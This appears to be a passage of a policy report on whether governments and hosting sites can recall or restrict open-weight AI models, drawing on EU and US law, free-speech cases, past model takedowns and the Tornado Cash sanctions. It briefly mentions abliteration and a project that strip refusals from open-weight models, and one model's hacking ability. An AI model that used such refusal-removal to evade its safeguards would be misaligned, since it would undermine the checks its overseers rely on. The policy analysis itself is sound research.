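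Hubs are another gap. The Act calls a business that passes a product along the supply chain a "distributor", but that term, like recall, applies only to AI systems, so a hub that stores a bare model may have no role under the Act. The hub could still take the files down voluntarily once the developer had agreed to a recall. If the developer refused, the Commission would need another law to compel the hub.

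The difficulty of acting after a model's release also shaped the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

### What the Commission has done so far

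The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers. One set of questions, on safety and security, went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data, and reports of how many companies received it range from about 20 to more than 30.

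On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The question concerned hosted models, which their developers could actually recall.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. Several civil-society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, market removal and fines. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, campaigns for stricter AI rules and would have had every reason to report a recall. The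 only publicly reported enforcement up to that point was requests for information, so the recall power remains untested even on a hosted model.

The work involved may explain part of the delay. Virkkunen told reporters that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them required expertise and enough time. Along with its questions, the Commission therefore sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

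### The US rules on foreign technology

The US has no counterpart to Article 93. Apart from export-control law, the closest federal power comes from Commerce Department rules on information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. The rules are based on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019 and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

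The Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction, or attach conditions to it, if a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction supplied the technology and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. These risks include catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy. The rules explicitly cover AI, and they define transactions to include acquiring, installing and using technology, as well as hosting applications for consumers to download. Commerce could plausibly argue that the rules apply to a US hub that distributes GLM-5.3 or a US company that runs it.

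The power depends on where a technology comes from, so these rules wouldn't apply to an equally dangerous model published by a US company. The rules also fit some risks better than others. They responded to the fear that a hostile government might use its companies' products to spy on or sabotage American networks, whereas the main worry about GLM-5.3's hacking ability is that unrelated criminals will use it.

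Commerce first used the rules to impose a full ban in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives constant updates from its maker. Commerce concluded that the Russian government could use that access to collect data or install malicious code. The order took effect in stages. It affected an antivirus program far more than a similar order would affect a set of model weights.

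| What Commerce did about Kaspersky | Date | Nearest equivalent for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Banned new agreements with US customers | 20 July 2024 | Ending sales of the developer's hosted service |
| Banned software updates and Kaspersky's cloud security network | 29 September 2024 | Little effect, since downloaded weights work without updates |
| Banned resale and use inside other companies' products | 29 September 2024 | Stopping US inference providers and products that use the model |
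| Let existing customers keep using the software | No ban | Leaving downloaded copies alone |

Much of the effect came from the ban on updates. An antivirus program that can't be updated for new threats soon becomes useless, so customers had a strong reason to replace it even though they were free to keep it. An open-weight model keeps working without updates. GLM-5.3 would find the same flaws after a ban as before, and it would stay useful until defenders had fixed them or a better model was released.

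The ban led Kaspersky to close its US business and transfer its US antivirus customers, reportedly about a million people, to a product called UltraAV. Some of them complained that the new program had appeared on their computers without their explicit consent. The ban changed what software people used, but its effect on security is much harder to judge, because the Commerce Department was trying to prevent espionage that might not have happened even without the ban.

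The case was also slow. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce in 2021, almost three years before the ban. Commerce's rules normally allow 180 days for a review, which is longer than the four-month lag CAISI estimated for GLM-5.3.

The 1977 law also doesn't let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, which could include model weights. In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked the Trump administration's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Kaspersky order didn't cover purely informational training and advice. A developer or hub would probably argue that a file of published numbers is informational too, while the government would compare it to software that does a job. The wording of the exception doesn't obviously favour either side.

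### Whether publishing weights counts as speech

Even a new law on AI models would have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The most relevant cases come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Two of the three judges held that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another. They therefore found that the licensing system that applied to his program was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that it gave officials too much discretion. The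 judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software might not be expressive. They did not decide whether the ruling also covered object code, the form that computers run and people can rarely read.

The ruling has little formal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

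*Junger v. Daley*, decided by another appeals court in 2000, still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government could regulate what the code does if the rule served a substantial interest and didn't restrict more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

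A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld a restriction on publishing code. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs and was ordered to take it down. The court agreed that computer code could be speech, but allowed the order because it was aimed at what the program did. Copies were all over the web by then. A government that wanted a hub to remove GLM-5.3 would rely heavily on this case, since it could describe the order as a restriction on a hacking tool.

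None of these rulings clearly applies to weights. Weights resemble object code more than an essay, because an automated training process sets them and no one can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers study weights directly to learn how models work, and publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That decision didn't settle whether weights are speech.

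Who brings the challenge also matters. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Z.ai would probably have no claim of its own. A US hub could defend its own right to publish, and US users could argue that they have a right to receive the model. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1965, when it struck down a law that hindered the delivery of foreign communist propaganda.

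Congress has broader power than an agency acting under an old law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to US app stores and hosting companies. The justices relied on the risk that China could collect data on the app's 170 million American users. But a downloaded model need not send anything back to its developer, so Congress would have to justify a law against open weights by the harm that users could do with them.

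An order against one hub would also be open to the objection that the files were available from another, as soon as they were. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar information. *Corley* shows that courts can reject this objection, but wider availability still makes it harder to argue that the benefits of restricting speech outweigh the harm.

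### Monitoring first and restricting later

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study possible restrictions on open weights. According to Toh and Jain, the agency's July 2024 report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they became more capable.

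The NTIA proposed a cycle in which the government would collect evidence on open-weight models, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if a model crossed one, for example by restricting access to certain weights. This position was defensible at the time because restrictions would certainly have burdened researchers and small companies to prevent harms that nobody had measured. It depended on the government being ready to make the comparison and act when the evidence changed.

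President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to release open models. Some of the monitoring has still gone ahead. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the sort of evidence that the NTIA wanted, but they set no threshold for action, and CAISI has no power to restrict a model.

The joint House investigation found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The House Homeland Security Committee contrasts these models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. A model that has been renamed and built into another product is much harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

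### State laws

California and New York have laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither law gives the state a general power to recall published weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

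The California law applies to open-weight models because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. It can therefore affect what a developer must disclose at release, but it doesn't give the attorney general authority to withdraw the files if the model is found to be dangerous months later.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect in January 2027. Even the original ban targeted the developer's decision to release a model, so it would not have affected copies that other people already held.

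California's law probably doesn't cover GLM-5.3, although five organisations found the model unusually good at hacking. To spare smaller developers, the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and about 15 times the estimate for GLM-5. GLM-5.3 would exceed that threshold only if its later training used far more computation than GLM-5's original run.

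### The UK and China

The UK tests models but has no general power to restrict them. UK AISI can publish a hazard finding, as it did with CAISI on Kimi K3, but it can't order a developer or hub to act on the finding. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found that the country had no targeted framework for advanced open-weight models and expected an AI bill later that year, but no such bill has become law.

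British criminal law could still apply to individuals. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A person who uploads a derivative of GLM-5.3 and advertises it to criminals might well commit that offence. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model for programmers would be much harder to prosecute, because most of the model's users have lawful purposes.

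China can put far more pressure on Z.ai than any foreign government can. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, though they focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and user rights, according to *Beyond the Binary*. China also restricts exports of some technologies, and it added certain AI technologies to the list in 2020. The state also has financial influence, since leading developers depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

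The committee also says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. This claim is second-hand, and the committee wants the US to depend less on Chinese AI. The claim also fits poorly with the committee's finding that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Beijing may want both, letting ordinary models spread abroad while keeping the strongest ones at home.

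Such a policy could keep a future model like GLM-5.3 from reaching foreign users. Neither the US government nor the EU has the legal power to do this. For weights already released, the Chinese government could order Z.ai to close its download pages and could have the files removed from ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba owns. It could not have them removed from foreign hubs.

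## Case histories of models and files removed from hosting sites

No government is publicly known to have ordered a hosting site to remove an AI model because of what the model could do. The closest precedents are five removals that developers or hosting sites started themselves, and a 2013 US State Department order that made a company take down plans for a 3D-printed gun. Copies survived in all six cases.

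| Case | Who removed the files | Time public before removal | Where copies turned up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Days | Internet Archive |
| LLaMA, 2023 | GitHub, at Meta's request | About 17 days after the leak | BitTorrent and other sites |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft | Hours | Hugging Face and inference providers |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | About 22 months | Hugging Face |
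| VibeVoice, 2025 | Microsoft | About 10 days | Hugging Face and GitHub |
| Gun files, 2013 | Defense Distributed, on a government order | About three days | The Pirate Bay |

### How a hub takes a model down

A hub can remove a model for breaking the site's rules. Hugging Face bans impersonation without consent, and a co-founder cited that rule when he removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The site kept similar models of President Biden. Hubs can enforce their content rules without waiting for a court, but they also decide how consistently to apply them.

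A milder option is gated access, where the files stay on the site but users must identify themselves, accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading them. Gating fails once an approved user shares the files.

Legal complaints to US hubs often rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law. A copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the infringing files, and the host avoids liability if it removes them promptly. If the uploader objects, the host restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Because the procedure only protects copyright, a finding that a model is dangerous wouldn't give anyone grounds for a notice. A developer that has published a model under a permissive licence has also usually given up the right to complain about copies. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face makes this argument, and gives the hub's copyright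 address to any owner who reads the licence differently.

Hugging Face doesn't always comply with removal requests immediately. Stability AI once asked it to remove another company's upload of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, claiming that the model was leaked intellectual property. Hugging Face staff flagged the dispute in a public discussion thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, asked both companies to explain themselves there and waited for a formal request. Stability AI then withdrew the complaint.

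Users can also move files from one hub to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users did this with thousands of image models that one hub had banned. A hub could block exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But any change to a file changes its hash, so a compressed or fine-tuned derivative would not match.

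### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, published a language model trained largely on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, notes that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download it and produce more of the same. Kilcher had already done so, with a bot that made about 30,000 posts on the forum, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

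Hugging Face first switched off the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser, but left the files up. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that researchers could learn from the model and that its page carried clear warnings. According to The Gradient, Hugging Face then restricted access with a hastily built gating feature. Soon afterwards, it blocked downloads entirely. It replaced the page with a notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, which lists hate speech, spam and harassment among the misuses.

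All this took only days, but AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that over 1,000 users had already downloaded the model. Analytics India Magazine puts the number at over 1,400. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever* reports that João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued that the early downloads were a reason to remove the weights before they did more harm.

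A Hugging Face staff member wrote in *Conditions for availability* that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release and that it should have asked him to wait. Someone in the same discussion asked whether the model's page could link to a copy elsewhere. A staff member didn't think so, because a link would defeat the purpose of limiting access. Users could still find copies without one. The *GPT-4chan* page in text-generation-webui's documentation, written for people who run models on their own computers, says that Hugging Face has shut the model down and links to copies on the Internet Archive and another site.

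### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a 4chan user posted the whole package a week later through BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to one another. Others soon uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Meta responded with takedown requests. Its request to Hugging Face, quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, described one upload as unauthorised distribution and copyright infringement. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a project for downloading the model. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network because Meta had alleged that all or most of the forks also infringed its rights. A fork is a copy that a user makes through GitHub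 itself, so GitHub can trace it to the original project.

One letter thus led to the removal of 403 repositories, more than any other removal described here. But it did not cover copies that people had uploaded separately, and BitTorrent has no central host to notify. On 6 June, two senators wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability" and asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing it (U.S. Senate, 2023).

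Someone who posted Meta's notice on GitHub wanted to contest it, arguing that nobody can own the copyright in a neural network trained on public data. US courts have not settled that question.

Legal pressure may work better against derivatives whose makers are easy to find. The Heretic project, which removes refusals from open-weight models, deleted all its versions of Meta's Llama models after a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. That account is weak evidence because it reposts a Reddit thread. Even if it is accurate, an identifiable project's compliance does not show that its derivatives disappeared.

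### WizardLM-2

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, because it had skipped a safety test. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a removal on safety grounds. A team at the company's research lab in Beijing published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024, according to its model card. The team uploaded the largest model, with 141 billion parameters, and the smallest, and promised the third within days.

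Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises a report by The Information. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. About 20 minutes after the weights disappeared from Hugging Face, a user asked why. The WizardLM team replied that it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

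The weights had been public for only a few hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The largest version takes up about 282 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but its size didn't prevent copying. Users also preserved the documentation. On 16 April, xzuyn pointed the links on one re-upload to archived web pages (*Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*).

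Inference providers also kept the model. OctoAI, which sold access to open-weight models, had begun hosting it just before Microsoft withdrew it. The company listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to swap in other variants, so a search of its catalogue for "WizardLM" could easily have missed it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the withdrawal increased interest in the model, as Reddit users clamoured for a model they presumed was toxic.

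OctoAI then arranged its own toxicity test with Vijil, a company that sells AI evaluations. Vijil gave the model 9,900 provocative prompts in nine categories and used an automated detector to judge the answers. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.33%, compared with 89.46% for the model Microsoft built it from. OctoAI also reports 92.93% for another model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but that appears to be an arithmetic error, because that model's nine category scores average 98.49%, about the same as WizardLM-2's result.

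Both companies had services to sell, and Vijil ran a different test from the one Microsoft had skipped. The result still suggests that WizardLM-2 was no more toxic than models already easy to download. Microsoft had withdrawn the model because nobody had checked it. Requiring a check before release is sensible, but a missing check is a weak reason to expect that removing a model afterwards will reduce harm.

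The withdrawal did stop the release of the third model. The team had not yet uploaded it, so users had no copy to share.

Microsoft does not appear to have released the other two again, but it had little legal basis for demanding that anyone delete them, because it had published both under Apache 2.0, an irrevocable licence that allows redistribution. In July 2026, alpindale's re-upload, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads over the previous month. In October, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, still listed a price of $0.62 per million tokens on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

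### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York AI company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Researchers at Stanford had found that the dataset used to train the model contained links to child sexual abuse images, and identified the model as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. One of them, David Thiel, wanted developers to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

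Runway gave a different reason. It called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question had some influence, though Runway did not confirm it.

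A re-upload was available on the same hub within about ten days. In November 2025, the listing for Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed the figure 2.36 million next to that copy, where the site normally displays recent downloads. Users who didn't know about the copy could easily find it. In aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who had reached the dead page asked for help and got the name of a repository with the same content.

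### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into spoken conversations between up to four speakers. In an update dated 5 September on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code. It gave no examples. According to a log kept by users on GitHub (2025), Microsoft had taken down the whole repository and the models by 4 September, then restored the repository without the code a day later.

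The removal was partial. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a mirror of Microsoft's documentation, marks the larger model as disabled but still links to the smaller one. The smaller model's weights were still on Microsoft's Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, in August 2026.

Users restored the larger VibeVoice model and its code after Microsoft removed them. *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies on Hugging Face, traces the model to a version saved on 4 September and the code to a community project. By August 2026, Bezzam had adapted the model to Hugging Face's standard software library in *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which includes instructions for cloning a voice from a recording. A compressed version for smaller computers, cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, had 1,890 downloads in one month.

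Microsoft had tried to limit misuse with an audible disclaimer, a hidden watermark and logs of users' requests. The owner of the vibevoice-models collection claims that all these safeguards are built into the weights and survive in the copies. That can't be true of the logs, because a person who runs a copy privately sends no requests to Microsoft.

### The gun files of 2013

In early May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. On 8 May the State Department told the company to remove them, citing arms-export rules under which posting technical data online could count as an export because foreigners could download it. Wilson complied the next day. By the company's count, people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days, and users soon uploaded them to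 The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that ignored such orders.

The State Department had told the company to keep the files offline until officials decided whether the export rules applied. About two years later, they decided that the rules did apply. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, partly on free-speech grounds, and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. An appeals court refused in 2016, reasoning that files released in the meantime would stay online for good even if the government eventually won. The fact that published files can't be recalled therefore helped the government, at least with files that were not yet public.

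In 2018 the Trump administration settled a lawsuit with Defense Distributed and agreed to let the company publish its files for 3D-printed guns. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July, a few days after the company had put files back online. The government argued that some of the plans were already available elsewhere. The judge replied that posting a file on an open website could still be harmful even if a determined person could already find it in a remote corner of the internet.

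The dispute continued until 2021, when another appeals court let the administration move the files under the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules also required a licence to post plans that a printer could use directly. After eight years, the government still had a legal basis for restricting publication, but people could find the original plans anyway.

### What nobody counted

None of these removals made the files unavailable, since copies survive elsewhere. It is unclear how many people the removals kept from getting the files. People who find a dead link and lose interest leave no record, and neither do those who never hear of the model because no well-known company hosts it any more.

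Later download counts can't fill this gap. WizardLM-2's 9,808 downloads in a month are hard to interpret without knowing how many Microsoft's own page would have attracted, and that page was up for only hours. The Stable Diffusion figure may also include many repeat downloads by automated systems.

These cases may make removal look less effective than it is. Journalists wrote about WizardLM-2 because users had shared it widely. If a developer deleted an unpopular model and nobody re-uploaded it, the removal would have succeeded but probably gone unreported.

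None of these cases involved a sustained effort to find and remove copies. Microsoft left one VibeVoice model online, and Hugging Face hosted re-uploads of three of the withdrawn models. A hub that blocked exact copies, searched for derivatives and kept removing them might make a model considerably harder to find. BitTorrent and private copies would remain, and those matter most for skilled attackers. Bengio and colleagues judge removal to be a significant barrier. These cases don't show whether that is true for people who rely on a familiar website.

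### GLM-5.3's status on the hubs

The German news report *GLM-5.3* confirms that Z.ai put the model's weights on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026. The weights were still free to download around the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. CAISI had published its assessment of the model by then. No authority is publicly known to have asked Z.ai or Hugging Face to remove it.

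Other people's versions were online the day the model was released, including Unsloth AI's *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, a set of compressed copies. Compression stores each parameter less precisely, which lets the model run on less hardware but usually lowers its quality. According to the German report, the compressed model still needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

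Versions altered to suppress refusals are a bigger concern. Anthropic made one of GLM-5.3 for its tests by abliteration, a technique that changes the weights, and the share of harmful requests the model refused fell to 6%. Tom's Hardware notes that abliterated versions of open-weight models are not uncommon on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether anyone has published one of GLM-5.3 there.

Z.ai would have different legal options for its two models. Its Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists a custom licence, which might give the company grounds to complain about copies that break the terms. The smaller *GLM-5.3-Flash*, which also built a working exploit in Anthropic's tests, has an MIT licence, so anyone may redistribute it. Z.ai could delete its own page for that model but would have almost no basis for a copyright notice against the copies.

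## Measured effects of restricting software that anyone can copy

The best evidence on restricting software that nobody can delete comes from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. After the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, the software kept running, but weekly use fell by about 72% and stayed low for years. The evidence on AI models is weaker. Researchers have counted image models that imitate real people and language models with their refusals removed, but these counts don't compare use before and after a restriction.

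### The sanction on Tornado Cash

Cryptocurrencies record transactions on public ledgers called blockchains, where anyone can see which address sent money to which. Tornado Cash users deposited a fixed amount, such as one ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), into a pool with other people's identical deposits. They later withdrew the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that showed they had made one of the deposits but not which one.

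Each Tornado Cash pool is a program that runs on the blockchain. The developers gave up the power to change these programs in 2020, so by 2022 nobody could switch them off. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) prohibited people and companies in the US from dealing with Tornado Cash. OFAC alleged that people had used the service to launder over $7 billion since 2019. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges began blocking transactions involving it, but anyone with the technical knowledge could still use the pools directly.

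*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares activity on Ethereum before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before the sanction | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
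| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The comparison has no control group, such as a similar mixer that was not sanctioned. But the fall was so sudden that it is hard to attribute to anything but the sanctions. The price of Tornado Cash's token, which gives holders a vote on how the project is run, peaked the day before the announcement and then lost 60% within days, so investors apparently didn't expect the sanctions.

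Other studies found larger falls. According to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), daily deposits had dropped by about 83% in the period up to 1 October 2022. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked the official pools on three blockchains until June 2025 and reported that activity on each fell by more than 90% within a month.

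The 90% figure for Ethereum is doubtful. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools averaged over 3,800 deposits a week before the sanction, but their table lists only 201,751 deposits from the launch to June 2025. At that rate, the pools would have reached this total in about a year, and they had been open for more than two and a half years when OFAC imposed the sanction. The 3,800 figure may describe a peak. The New York Fed's average fits the table much better, so 72% is the safer estimate.

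### Whether the mixer still worked

A mixer hides its users better when more people use it. An observer who tries to guess who made a particular withdrawal has a one in a thousand chance of being right if the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, but is certain to be right if it holds only one.

Many users withdrew their money right after the sanction was announced, but Brownworth and colleagues found that balances then climbed through 2023. The average balance was higher after the sanction than before it in the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether, and lower only in the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money. These averages somewhat overstate the recovery because the earlier period includes months when the pools were new and nearly empty. Still, the remaining users had a reasonable number of other users to hide among.

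Cristodaro and colleagues disagree, reporting that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanction, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Their table again suggests a smaller decline. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, roughly a quarter less than 200,000. Some of that money may belong to people afraid to withdraw it, but it still adds to the crowd that other users hide in.

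### Which intermediaries complied

A transaction takes effect only when someone adds it to the blockchain in a batch called a block. In August 2022, companies called miners added the blocks. Ethermine, the miner that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them after the announcement.

Ethereum replaced its miners a month later. Specialised firms called builders now choose the transactions in most blocks, and participants called proposers pick which builder's block to add to the chain. For almost a year, builders mostly ignored the sanction, and the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. On 17 August 2023, a court ruled that OFAC could sanction this kind of software. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, according to Brownworth and colleagues.

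They conclude that legal clarity changed the builders' minds. It may have, but US prosecutors charged two of the Tornado Cash developers on 23 August, six days after the ruling, and the builders could have been reacting to that instead.

Tornado Cash transactions kept going through, but almost all of them now depended on a single firm, Titan Builder, which made about 11% of Ethereum's blocks. The two largest proposers, which together added 40% of blocks, accepted these transactions throughout. They don't seem to have done so for the money, since blocks with these transactions paid proposers 15% to 23% less in priority fees.

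Use of the mixer collapsed in August 2022, when most of the firms that process transactions were still willing to handle those from the mixer. The builders refused them a year later, after most of the decline. The sanction therefore seems to have worked mainly by scaring users away and by taking the convenient ways to reach the mixer offline. Both happened at the same time, so the studies can't separate their effects.

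### After the sanction ended

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers under the 1977 emergency law. The law lets the government block foreign property, and the court held that programs nobody can own, control or change are not property. The sanctions had cut use by almost three-quarters, but OFAC had no authority to impose them, at least on the programs themselves.

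The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no visible resurgence in the following three months, though they mention a limited recovery in their abstract, so any increase must have been small. They didn't test the effect of the appeals ruling separately, but they describe weekly activity on Ethereum as staying in the low hundreds from 2023 to 2025, a period that includes the ruling.

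Three months is a short time to judge a recovery, and users still had reason for caution because one of the developers was awaiting trial in New York. Still, lifting the legal threat did not reverse the decline, even though the software had worked all along. People had lost the habit or found something else.

These studies don't show how much money laundering the sanction prevented, because transaction counts don't distinguish criminals from people who want privacy. Law-abiding Americans had the strongest reason to stop using the software, and a hacking group already breaking the law abroad had much less to lose by continuing.

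The early deposits fit that worry. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million, an average of roughly $129,000 each. Only 75 of these addresses had made a deposit before the sanction. The others did not necessarily belong to new users, because anyone can create an address for free. But the sanction clearly did not deter some people with large sums to hide.

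There is little evidence that users moved to a direct competitor. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* also tracked a second mixer, which had almost no activity in July 2022 and only slightly more in August. The paper didn't track the many other ways to move money between addresses, so users may have gone elsewhere without being counted.

### Image models of real people

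The closest AI equivalent is a ban by Civitai, a site for sharing image models, on models designed to imitate real people. Many users made sexual deepfakes with these models. Researchers have good data from before the ban but patchy data from after it.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

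Most of these models are LoRAs, small add-on files that enable an existing image generator to produce something new, such as a particular person's face. Making one takes as few as 20 photos, about 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card. Download counts don't measure how many sexual images people made, since one file can produce any number of images or none.

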